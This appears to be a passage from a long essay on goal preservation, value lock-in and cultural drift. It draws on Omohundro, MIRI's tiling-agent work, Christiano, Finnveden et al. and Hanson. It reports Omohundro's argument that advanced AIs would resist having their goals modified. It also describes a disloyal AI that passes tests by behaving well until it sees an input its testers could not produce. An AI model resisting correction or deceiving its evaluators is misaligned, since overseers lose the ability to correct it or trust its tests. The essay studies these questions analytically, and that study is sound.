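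The last condition is a strong advantage for defence over attack, which would let a group ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this protection until farmers learned to cross oceans. Assadi places Shulman's plan under this condition because agents who compete now and pursue their values later must be able to defend what they have gained.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least

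*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts these at 50%, 60% and 60% must accept at least an 18% chance of an evolutionary future, assuming that humanity survives. The figure is a lower bound because competition could continue even if one of the conditions holds. For example, a world government could choose not to stop it.

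Assadi offers no estimates of his own. He argues that a person needs very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility, but less confidence is enough because the probabilities are multiplied. Giving each failure a 20% chance puts the bound at 0.8%. However, the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier failures. A world too divided to form a government is probably also bad at keeping treaties, so anyone who gives the first failure 20% should usually give the second a good deal more.

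### Distance and bans on expansion

Distance makes government and treaties harder to maintain. Sending a message to the nearest star beyond the sun and getting a reply would take more than eight years, and doing the same across the Milky Way could take 200,000. If a colony 1,000 light-years away changed its values, its founders would find out 1,000 years later, and any ship they sent to intervene would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive.

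The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) explains, the argument follows Thomas Hobbes, who thought people need a powerful ruler to keep the peace. Torres believes no such ruler is possible between the stars, so colonies would fall into a war of all against all. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Even peaceful colonies can drift apart because nobody is close enough to correct them.

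Bostrom thought a singleton could solve the problem by giving every colonist it sent out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require colonists to give their offspring the same desire, with stricter standards for checking this as technology improved. The singleton could wait to settle space widely until it had the technology to do this.

Both this proposal and Shulman's patient agents need a goal to survive a very long series of handovers. If a singleton can pass on a goal that way, separate civilizations might be able to as well, which weakens the case for a singleton. Bostrom's version requires less, since only one desire has to last while everything else about the colonists may change. But a colony that lost that desire could grow for thousands of years before anyone noticed.

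In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects a world government to form within a few centuries and to manage population growth, economic competition and value drift. A single colony that escaped its control and kept expanding could undo all of this, so the government might forbid interstellar settlement. The political scientist Daniel Deudney wants humanity to give up colonising space because he thinks it carries more risk than reward, according to Centauri Dreams' review of his book, *Dark Skies* (2020).

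A ban would have to stop every escape attempt. If the chance of a successful escape were only one in a million each year, the chance of at least one within a million years would be about 63%. The ban would also leave its supporters weak if they met a civilization that had kept expanding. In posts collected in *Our Future*, Hanson estimates that such civilizations spread at about half the speed of light and that ours would meet one in roughly a billion years if it expanded too. He suspects that so remote a danger would matter little to a government worried about rebels. That government would also have to preserve its commitment to the ban as each generation of officials, human or artificial, replaced the last.

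## Whether an agent can pass its goals on unchanged, from 2008

Bostrom's singleton and Shulman's colonists would have to keep their goals. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would at least try to protect their goals from modification unless their designers deliberately prevented it.

### Why an agent that plans ahead guards its goals

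The argument applies to any agent that predicts the effects of its actions and picks the ones that best serve its present goals. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist tries to turn a book-loving agent into one that enjoys burning books. The agent resists because it judges the change by its present goals, and by those goals a future of burning books would be a disaster, however much its future self enjoyed it. An agent that loved burning books would resist becoming a librarian for the same reason.

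In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, he pointed out that self-modification can have lasting effects. An agent that improves its algorithms will perform better for the rest of its existence, but if it subtly changes its goals in the process, it may behave badly by the standard of its original goals for just as long. He therefore expected such agents to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to spell out their goals so that later versions would know what to serve.

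Omohundro listed three exceptions in which an agent might change its own goals. It might have a strange goal about its goals, such as wanting its stored goal to have the value zero. It might delete parts of its goals that it never expected to use, if storing them took up a lot of space. The third exception, which he credited to Shulman, is that an agent could deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and letting them see it. Similarly, an agent whose goals frighten its neighbours might adopt some of theirs so that they leave it alone, and once it has really changed, it has no reason to change back. Agents that can inspect one another's minds may therefore trade away goals they would otherwise have protected.

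The argument also fits some goals better than others. Someone who hopes to grow wiser wants some of her goals to change. Still, people often try to bind their future selves or their successors. Tomasik's examples are marriage vows and corporate bylaws. He thinks societies' goals have drifted anyway partly because humans cannot copy themselves exactly or return their brains to an earlier state.

### Copying errors and majority votes

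An agent that strongly wants to pass on its goals unchanged may still make a mistake in doing so. If each handover carries an independent 0.1% risk of corrupting the goals, they have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

Keeping spare copies helps enormously. Suppose the agent keeps three copies of its goals, passes on each one separately, and then overwrites any copy that disagrees with the other two. The lineage now loses its goals only if at least two copies go wrong at the same handover. If each copy goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of this is

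3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>

For *p* = 0.1%, that is about 3 in a million. The risk over 10,000 handovers falls from near certainty to about 3%. Five copies would reduce it to about 0.01%.

These figures depend on the copies failing independently. Copies of a goal might share a software bug, or several copies of an agent might accept the same bad argument, and a vote among them would then miss the error. If one corruption in ten affects every copy at once, each handover carries a 0.01% risk that adding copies can't reduce. Over 10,000 handovers, that adds up to a 63% chance of failure. Voting also detects only disagreement between copies, so it can't correct a goal that the founders wrote down wrong.

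According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), agents would create copies or proxies and spread them out for safety, but each agent would still want to preserve itself because it would be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of that of its copies or proxies. An agent has even more reason to doubt a successor with a new design.

### Trusting a smarter successor

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its exact moves. If they could have, they could have played as well as it did. But they understood how it searched for good moves, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. *Vingean reflection* uses this example to explain how one can trust a mind without foreseeing its exact actions. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the idea to self-improving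 AI. They wanted an initial agent to reason reliably about future versions of itself that might far surpass human intelligence (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simplified version of the problem in 2013. They wanted to design "tiling" agents, which approve of successors like themselves, so that the same properties repeat in each generation like tiles across a floor.

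In the basic model, a parent acts only after proving that the action is safe. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same mathematics. The parent doesn't know what the child's actions will be, so it can't check each one. Instead, it has to know that whatever the child proves safe really is safe. Nik Weaver noted in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that this is harder than approving a single judgement, because the parent has to vouch for every judgement the child might make.

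A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this. Suppose that, for every statement, an agent accepts that the statement is true if the agent can prove it. Now take any statement *P*, such as "2 + 2 = 5".

1. The agent constructs a sentence *L* that means "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Any system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can express such a sentence.
2. If *L* is provable, the agent can prove *L*, and it can also prove that *L* is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of *P*. So if *L* is provable, *P* is provable.
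3. The agent accepts that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. So if *L* is provable, *P* is true.
4. This is exactly what *L* means, so the agent has now proved *L*.
5. *L* is therefore provable, and by step 3, *P* is true.

The agent has "proved" that 2 + 2 = 5. It could prove anything else in the same way, including that a disastrous action is safe. An agent whose mathematics is free of contradictions therefore cannot adopt a general rule of trusting its own proofs, or those of a child that reasons exactly as it does.

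The parent could instead build a child with weaker mathematics. The parent can consistently assume that the child's proofs are reliable, but the child cannot assume this about its own proofs, so it has to build a still weaker grandchild. Each generation can prove less than the one before, and after a finite number of generations, an agent can no longer trust a successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to avoid this decline, though neither would suit a real agent. One is an endless chain of mathematical systems in which each can prove the next one reliable, but an agent that used it would believe that standard set theory contradicts itself. The other uses an unknown number that falls by one with each generation. A parent can trust its child only if this number is above zero, and the parent can never prove that it is. Weaver called their constructions clever but nonstandard.

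He also mentioned the simpler option of limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A comment on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, similarly suggests that an AI could become very powerful even if the top level of its learning algorithm stayed fixed. The machine would then never have to approve a replacement for that part, but it also couldn't fix any flaw in it.

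Later researchers have removed some of the difficulty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's obstacle and proposes two that avoid it. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit themselves to in advance. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

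In Demski and colleagues' simplest result, the agent chooses its whole plan of action at once, so it never has to trust a later self. Not satisfied with this, they turned to a more realistic version in which the agent makes each decision separately and knows only that its later decisions will follow the same rule. This version needs strong assumptions. The agent's rewards and punishments must depend only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks, and each self-modification may change only one response. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be, which they compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you know the move. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of notes extending their work, an error in this estimate does not grow as it passes through the proof, but that alone does not guarantee tiling.

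Even a realistic theorem of this kind would show only that an agent has no reason to change its goals on purpose, and they could still change by accident. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was wise, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

In a 2014 publication that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that modifies itself a billion times is bound to go wrong if it doesn't prove its changes correct, but has at least some chance if it does. However, an agent might make far fewer changes. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are practical for the opaque learned systems that seem most likely to lead to general AI. He suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the harder it is to prove anything about it, and adds that rivals may force AIs to improve themselves in a hurry.

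### Machine heirs and the distribution of influence

In 2014 Christiano approached the question through ownership. In his starting model, whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. People who spend part of their wealth own a shrinking share of resources, while people who reinvest everything own a growing share, until the most patient own nearly everything. Shares then stop changing, so the fraction of the world's resources backing a given set of values, such as 1%, stays the same.

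He knew that human history looks nothing like this, since the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world. He thought this was mainly because people are the most important resource, and nobody who controls the present generation can really control the next. He gave four reasons why influence decays and argued that machines could reverse each of them.

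Children do not reliably share their parents' values, so a value that 1% of people hold today may be much rarer or more common in the next generation. But owners could eventually choose the values of new machines directly. If 1% of machines held some value and owned 1% of resources, they could build successors that held the same value and owned the same share.

Owners of capital also miss out on most of the world's income, because it goes to workers. By Christiano's figures, someone with 1% of all capital collects only about 0.3% of world output. If machines did all the work, the same person would own about 1% of those machines and collect 1% of labour income too.

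Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes, but Christiano thought machines might win political representation, since they could argue as persuasively as humans and seem just as sympathetic. If 1% of the machines with a political voice shared an owner's values, there would be no particular reason to expect politics to work against those values.

Finally, owners die, and managers who share their aims exactly are hard to find. A machine manager could be built to share those aims, and once technology had stabilized, it or its copies could stay in charge indefinitely.

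Christiano saw a good chance that a world with human-level machines would behave like his model, though he called this far from certain. He also warned that the arrival of such machines might first shift a great deal of influence to machines with alien values. All four reversals require that owners can give machines the values they intend. He therefore explains how reliable handovers would affect the distribution of influence, but gives little reason to expect them. The model also would not preserve today's mix of values, because shares of influence settle only after patient investors have outgrown everyone else.

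Tomasik replied that investors earn uneven returns. They could all hold the same index fund, but some would still bet on particular companies, and some opportunities, such as very young start-ups, are hard to buy through a fund. Christiano agreed that actual shares could vary a lot and said he meant only that they would stay the same on average.

That is a weak kind of stability. If two lineages start equally rich, and in each period luck makes one of them 10% richer relative to the other, each lineage's expected share of their combined wealth stays at 50%. But after 10,000 periods, there is about an 80% chance that one is at least ten times as rich as the other.

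Tomasik's second reply is that property rights may not survive political upheaval, since almost every political institution that once seemed robust has fallen, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. Christiano answered that destroying half of all capitalists at random would not change anyone's expected share. But losses in war are not random. People with similar values tend to live near one another, and Germany suffered heavy losses in the Second World War partly because of what the Nazi regime stood for. Coalitions also form against whoever seems about to dominate, which makes a large share of power harder to keep. Christiano agreed that if 10% of people held some value, everyone else might join forces to eliminate it.

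Tomasik also doubts that future AIs will have goals that can be copied neatly. A single agent with a precisely written goal might preserve it by copying it into every later version. But brains, economies and ecosystems consist of many competing parts, and their overall behaviour depends on the balance among those parts. If advanced AI develops in the same way, its goals may not be stored in any single place. A world government could try to force one goal on every part, and Tomasik thinks this would be easier in a digital society, where the government could edit rebellious impulses out of the code. On balance, he leans towards thinking that preserving goals is quite hard.

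### Stored minds and institutions run by AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, are more optimistic that goals can be passed on unchanged. They define lock-in as a change after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could then build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, though they do not predict that anyone will.

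The plan begins with storing minds, which could answer new questions that written records are not detailed enough to settle. For example, nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought of a new technology. A stored mind might be a digital emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

Keeping such a file intact is the easy part. Suppose a bit in a computer's memory flips by accident about once every 180 million years. If engineers kept five copies of each bit and reset them to the majority value every day, a petabyte of data would have only about a one-in-10,000 chance of any lasting error in a billion years. They would also need to replace hardware as it wore out and store further copies far apart, so that an earthquake or a meteor could not destroy them all.

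Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it does not stop an agent's goals from changing as the agent learns. An AI that acts in the world has to learn new facts and habits, and this may alter its goals if they are spread through the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be. Its goals may also depend on concepts whose meaning shifts as its understanding of the world changes.

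Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that when a hard question comes up, the institution should start a fresh copy of the original stored mind, tell it what it needs to know and ask for a ruling. However many centuries have passed, each fresh copy is only one handover away from the founders, so errors do not build up from one generation to the next. To reduce the influence of any one briefing, the institution can give several copies the same facts in different orders and let them argue. Less informed copies can check whether the better informed ones have abandoned a rule that they never wanted to break.

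AIs that do everyday work would need different precautions. The institution could reset them often to a tested state, have several do the same task, and assign supervisors who spend less time on the material and so are less likely to be corrupted by it. It could also test AIs in simulations and inspect their internal computations. A disloyal AI could still pass the tests by behaving well until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a particular enormous number. The proposed remedies are to supervise an AI whenever it receives such an input and to look for disloyal intentions inside it.

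If some argument kept changing the AIs' values, a sufficiently cautious institution could stop them from considering it. It could even halt all progress in philosophy or technology. This would make the institution more stable, but the result might be terrible if its original values were mistaken. A civilization that stopped technological progress too early might also be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

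As for outside threats, the authors cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilization this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be 63%. But they expect an AI civilization to survive most of these disasters, because the worst ones kill mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power. They are more concerned about alien civilizations, which might be stronger than ours when we met them. Human rebels would be a smaller problem for an institution that already dominated the world and could build as many loyal AIs as it needed.

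The paper presents its arguments about storage and outside threats as solid, but expresses less confidence that AIs can be given the intended values and made to keep them. It expresses especially high confidence that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since the civilization could choose to stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, it concludes that a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years.

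Their safeguards remain vulnerable to shared mistakes. All the fresh judges are copies of the same mind, so a flaw in its reasoning could lead every one of them to accept the same bad argument, in whatever order they heard the facts. One reader of the report imagined a civilization devoted to happiness that adopts a supposedly more efficient way of producing it because of a subtly wrong argument. Banning philosophy might not help, because engineers also face philosophical questions when they decide whether a new technology is safe. Tomasik raises the related problem that human minds asked to approve an AI's decisions might be unable to form sensible opinions about a galaxy-wide network of much faster and better informed minds.

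A technically feasible plan may still require a civilization to give up most of what it could have achieved. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a society with AGI could be so rich that the sacrifice needed for stability would seem small. That is plausible for an institution without rivals, but one that has to compete may be unable to rely on slow, heavily supervised AIs. Their case is therefore strongest for a singleton that has already solved alignment, and much weaker for a world of competing powers.

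### Lasting influence without fixed goals

The philosopher William MacAskill drew on this work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In it, he answers the objection that, apart from preventing extinction, anything people do now will "wash out" over time. He argues that events within our lifetimes could affect the value of civilization for as long as it lasts, and expects this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be.

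Some of his mechanisms give people more control over what comes after them. An AI could enforce a constitution and consult its original version about disputes, much as if Americans could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution meant. Rulers could live indefinitely, or fill the army and police with copies of themselves. People could choose the values of the beings they create, and could edit their own minds so that no evidence would change a favourite belief. Other mechanisms remove sources of disruption. Inventions would stop upsetting society once there was nothing important left to invent, and conquest would end if one power ruled the world or if defence became much easier than attack.

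Preserving an institution's founders would also preserve their disagreements, and the founders could still change their minds. Madison and Hamilton, for example, disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. Madison opposed the first bank, but in 1816 he signed a law creating another.

Longer lives might matter less than MacAskill suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Dictators mostly lose power in other ways, so immortality wouldn't extend their rule much without protection against coups and defeat. MacAskill expects AI to provide that protection, but then his argument depends mainly on loyal AI.

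He also describes a "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods would last more than a million years. If the leaders had a 90% chance of surviving each period, they would have a 17% chance of surviving all seventeen, but at 99% they would have an 84% chance. If their risk of failure began at 10% and halved with every period, they would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The plan can therefore work, but only if security improves very quickly, because even keeping the risk at 1% per period means halving the annual risk each time the period doubles.

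Critics point out that history has always been in flux. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a similar argument: if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. But this assumes that the state is permanent. Suppose a civilization has a 1% chance per century of locking in a set of values and, once locked in, a 0.1% chance per century of breaking free. In the long run it would spend about 91% of its time locked in, but not always to the same values. An observer during one of those periods might easily think the lock-in was permanent.

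MacAskill's conclusion can survive some of these objections because it doesn't require goals to be preserved. Early events may have lasting effects even if values keep changing, as long as later values depend on where the process began. He suggests that the American founders may be an example, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal ideas into the institutions that follow. But the Constitution they wrote also protected slavery, and many of them would have been startled by what Americans now mean by equality. The founders could shape the future for a very long time even if their descendants reject much of what they believed.

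## How far human values have moved, and the argument from cultural drift

In his 2018 post "On Value Drift", Hanson wrote that human values seem to change like a random walk over the long run, so he saw no obvious limit to how far they could drift. In a random walk, each step is independent of the ones before it, as when someone tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right.

### A random walk and a pull to the centre

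Suppose a single number represents how strongly a society holds some value, and each generation changes that number by a random step of typical size *s*. Two societies that start at the same number and change independently will typically be *s*√(2*n*) apart after *n* generations, which is about 14*s* after 100 generations and 141*s* after 10,000.

Now suppose that something also draws each generation 10% of the way back to a common centre. The typical gap is then

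*s*√(2(1 − 0.81<sup>*n*</sup>)/0.19)

which levels off near 3.2*s*. After 100 generations the societies are about as far apart as they will ever be. Even a pull of 1% would keep the gap to about 10*s*.

The dispute over unlimited drift is largely about whether human nature pulls values back. Children are born today with much the same appetites and emotions as children thousands of years ago, however much their parents' culture has changed, so a culture that works against those emotions has to overcome them in every generation. Many Israeli kibbutzim, for example, once had children sleep in communal houses instead of with their parents. Nearly all had given this up by the end of the twentieth century, though growing wealth and the example of the surrounding society probably also contributed.

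Human nature may also hold some values in place and leave others free to drift. If two societies have 40 values each and the 10% pull acts on 39 of them, the one free value accounts for about a third of the squared distance between the societies after 100 generations and 98% after 10,000. The total distance can grow without limit while the societies still roughly agree on 39 of the 40 values, so whether their founders would mind depends on which value was free.

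The number of values that can drift also matters. A random walk on a line or a two-dimensional grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance of ever returning is only about 34%, and it falls further as dimensions are added. A society may well return to its ancestors' view on one question, but if many of its values drift freely, it will probably never return to all of its ancestors' views at once.

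### What forty years of surveys show

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, to test whether countries' values are growing more alike. They put the answers to the 40 questions that appeared in every round on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the national averages were spread. Their data cover 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once.

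The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

These changes don't look very random, because most of the divergence came from rich Western countries moving in the same direction, towards tolerance and self-expression, while average answers in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Wealth alone does not explain this. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020, but the gap between their views of homosexuality widened by half. Yet the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child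 converged, rising from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and falling from 53% to 47% in Canada.

The divergence has slowed. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, Jackson and Medvedev found that values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. The gap in a pure random walk also grows more and more slowly, because it rises with the square root of time, so the slowdown does not by itself show a pull.

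Forty years is too short to tell the two models apart. Even after two generations, which is longer than that, the typical gap is 2.0*s* without a pull and 1.9*s* with one. The survey also can't detect unlimited change, because no answer can go above 1 and nobody can ask about a value that does not exist yet. Jackson and Medvedev warn that their result may be specific to the decades after decolonisation and around the end of the Cold War.

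A gap between countries is also different from a gap between ancestors and descendants, because societies that copy one another may stay close together while all moving away from their common past. Eriksson, in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, found some shared movement of this kind in a survey of 90 societies. Norms for everyday behaviour had loosened around the world over the previous twenty years, though people had become stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts.

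*Cultural Churn*, a preprint, measures how survey answers changed within 71 countries between 1989 and 2022. It uses a statistic from population genetics that is zero when two rounds of the survey have the same distribution of answers and rises as the distributions diverge. In some countries the change over several years was as large as the difference between two nations, while others hardly changed. The *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn* gives the United States an average score of 0.014 per interval and Egypt 0.075. Latvia scored 0.081 and Lithuania 0.073, but only for the interval in the 1990s that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union.

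Values tended to change more in countries whose economies and living standards developed faster. This fits Garfinkel's view that technological and economic change has caused much of the change in values. If he is right, values partly depend on circumstances, and they might stabilize if circumstances ever did. However, the score measures only the size of each change, so a country whose values shifted and then shifted back would score as high as one whose values kept moving in the same direction.

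### Do people change their minds, or do new people replace them?

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Either many people changed their minds, or supporters died and younger people with other views replaced them.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested two models of how a person answers the same question year after year. In the first, each answer is the last answer plus whatever has influenced the person since:

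*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>

In the second, each person has a fixed disposition *U*, and new influences wear off:

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *U* + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>

If *v* is random, the first model is a random walk inside one mind, and the second has a pull so strong that the person returns to the same baseline every time. Asking someone the same question three times can help distinguish the two. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If they do not last, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

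Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, using answers from Americans whom the General Social Survey interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Attitudes to gay rights were an exception. Lasting change was also more common among younger adults, and in public behaviour such as going to church.

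Vaisey and Kiley then reanalysed the same data with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They treated each question in each group of respondents as a separate case, which gave 536 cases. The fixed-disposition model fitted better in 71% of them and the lasting-change model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured lasting change in every group: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home and went to bars. None of these is a value in the strict sense.

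Four years is a short part of a life, and later work finds somewhat more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) reports strong evidence of lasting change as people age, though the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. In *Quantifying change*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that researchers have disagreed because they tested whether people change instead of measuring how much. How opinion changes may also depend on the subject. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) compared World Values Survey questions that people find easy to discuss with ones they find hard, and found that most of the change on the hard ones came from differences between generations.

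So values can follow a random walk across generations even though each adult's values tend strongly to return to their own baseline. These studies don't show that a new generation's baselines return to those of its great-grandparents. Most of the drift seems to happen when values pass from one generation to the next, which is also when the designers of a machine lineage would have the most control.

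### Attitudes that lasted six centuries

Some attitudes have persisted through many generations. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied German towns where Jews had lived in the Middle Ages. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, people in many of these towns blamed the Jews and murdered them, while other towns left them alone. Voigtländer and Voth found that the towns with medieval massacres also had more violence against Jews in the 1920s, gave more votes to the Nazi Party, and deported more of their Jewish residents after 1933.

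The two periods are about 23 generations apart, and for much of that time many of the towns had no Jewish residents. Hatred apparently passed from parents to children who had never met anyone it was aimed at. If each generation had moved 10% of the way toward a common centre, only about 9% of the original difference between towns would be left after 23 generations. Large random steps would also have made the original difference hard to detect. The result therefore suggests that, on this subject, the pull toward the centre was weak and the random steps were small.

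The link between the murders of 1348 and antisemitism 600 years later was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which is what we would expect if contact with outsiders makes local attitudes more alike. But a statistical link can be reliable without being strong, and neighbouring towns resemble each other in many ways, which can make an old event look like a better predictor than it is. Antisemitism was also partly a matter of belief rather than values, since the murderers accused Jews of poisoning wells. And 600 years is short compared with the thousands of generations covered by a forecast about the far future.

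### Hanson's later argument about cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has made the more specific and gloomier argument that the process which once kept cultures viable has broken down. *Our Big Oops* (2025) compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if its speed, the bends and the delay in steering are all within certain limits. Cultures likewise stay adaptive, meaning able to survive and spread, only if there is enough variety among them and enough selection between them to keep up with changes in the world and with their own internal drift.

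In Hanson's account, conditions three hundred years ago limited cultural drift. The world's population took about a thousand years to double, so life changed slowly. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures existed, and all of them resisted change. If one drifted into bad habits, its neighbours soon replaced it through war, famine or disease.

Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people treat activists who change the culture as heroes. The peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and Hanson thinks those are merging into a single culture led by a global elite. Cultures rarely die now because of peace and wealth. Selection among them comes mainly from differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

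Hanson does not think this applies to everything people do. A firm can try a new technology by itself, and if it fails, other firms can learn from that. But a person can't easily try a different norm about marriage or status while everyone around her keeps the old one. Such norms have to compete as parts of whole cultures, much as the features that define a species compete through the success or failure of species. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson also says that people are rightly cautious about changing anything that much else depends on, and that basic values should be the most extreme example.

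In the earlier model's terms, selection between cultures used to pull them towards whatever kept them alive. With a pull of 10% per generation, a culture typically stays within about 2.3*s* of that centre. If the pull weakens to 1%, the typical distance eventually grows to about 7*s*, or about 14*s* if the steps also double in size.

Hanson suggests that farming societies pushed people away from their natural inclinations, and that wealth now lets them return to forager ways, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less religion, war and hard work. This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 claim, because if much of modern value change is a return to old inclinations, it has a direction and a likely stopping point, at least while human nature stays as it is.

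Hanson's main evidence that the drift is harmful is falling fertility. He expects the world's population to peak and decline, and innovation to nearly stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would then take over. A group of 400,000 people, roughly the number of Amish in North America, would pass eight billion in about 290 years if it doubled every 20 years. Hanson thinks its descendants would grow rich, build another world culture and begin to drift too. In October 2026 he was still warning on his blog that civilizations might keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

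Jackson and Medvedev's survey results challenge the idea of a single world culture. Hanson called them mildly good news in *World Value Drift* (2024), but he thought that elites everywhere were probably closer to the Western trend and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. He also conceded that the growing difference in values doesn't seem closely related to fertility. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in countries as different as Sweden, Iran and South Korea. These countries may share a harmful norm, as Hanson believes, or city life, schooling and contraception may lower birth rates even under very different norms.

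*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post by a reader, asks who has a problem if the Amish replace modern liberal culture, since selection between cultures would then be working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would be lost, just as Romans who liked theirs had reason to prevent its replacement by Christianity. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes his worry much more ordinary, because anyone attached to a culture can fear its disappearance without a theory of cultural evolution. They would not be reassured if the culture survived by giving up everything its members cared about.

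Other readers doubted the forecast, suggesting that liberal branches might break away from the Amish as they grow, or that birth rates might recover. When someone doubted that innovation falls with population, Hanson replied that the best models and data show it does.

Readers who accept Hanson's diagnosis may still not like the remedies. He thinks breaking the world into many isolated groups would help but would slow innovation, and that bringing back war, poverty and disease would obviously cause severe harm. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, the philosopher Aron Vallinder (2023) draws a milder lesson from similar premises. Competition between groups has driven the rise of large-scale cooperation, so he advises against fixing any set of values too early and favours a society open to variation and competition.

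### Whether digital minds would escape

Human-level AI or emulated brains could make up for a shrinking human population. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (2024), Hanson asked whether they would also escape cultural drift. If people make these minds like their own, the minds will take their norms from a culture, which could drift like any other. The digital minds' economy might double every few months, so he compared the forces acting on them with that faster pace of change.

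He expected selection to become much stronger. As in Bostrom's scenario of multiplying uploads, wages would soon fall to subsistence unless governments limited copying. Cultures that managed badly would then fail, as poor peasant cultures did. One commenter objected that disease, at least, should be easy to prevent in a virtual world.

Hanson was less sure how varied digital cultures would be. Cheap travel and communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, but moving from human to digital life would require many new customs, and different groups might choose different ones. He saw no reason for internal drift to slow if digital minds inherited our admiration for people who change the culture. This view is more pessimistic than his 2018 suggestion that AI values might be stored in protected modules, though it concerns minds made to resemble us.

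If people kept digital minds in something like slavery, the minds could not form their own cultures, so selection between those cultures could not begin. Hanson considers this a neglected drawback of AI safety efforts. He would rather let digital minds change their values about as freely as humans would have changed theirs if digital minds had never existed.

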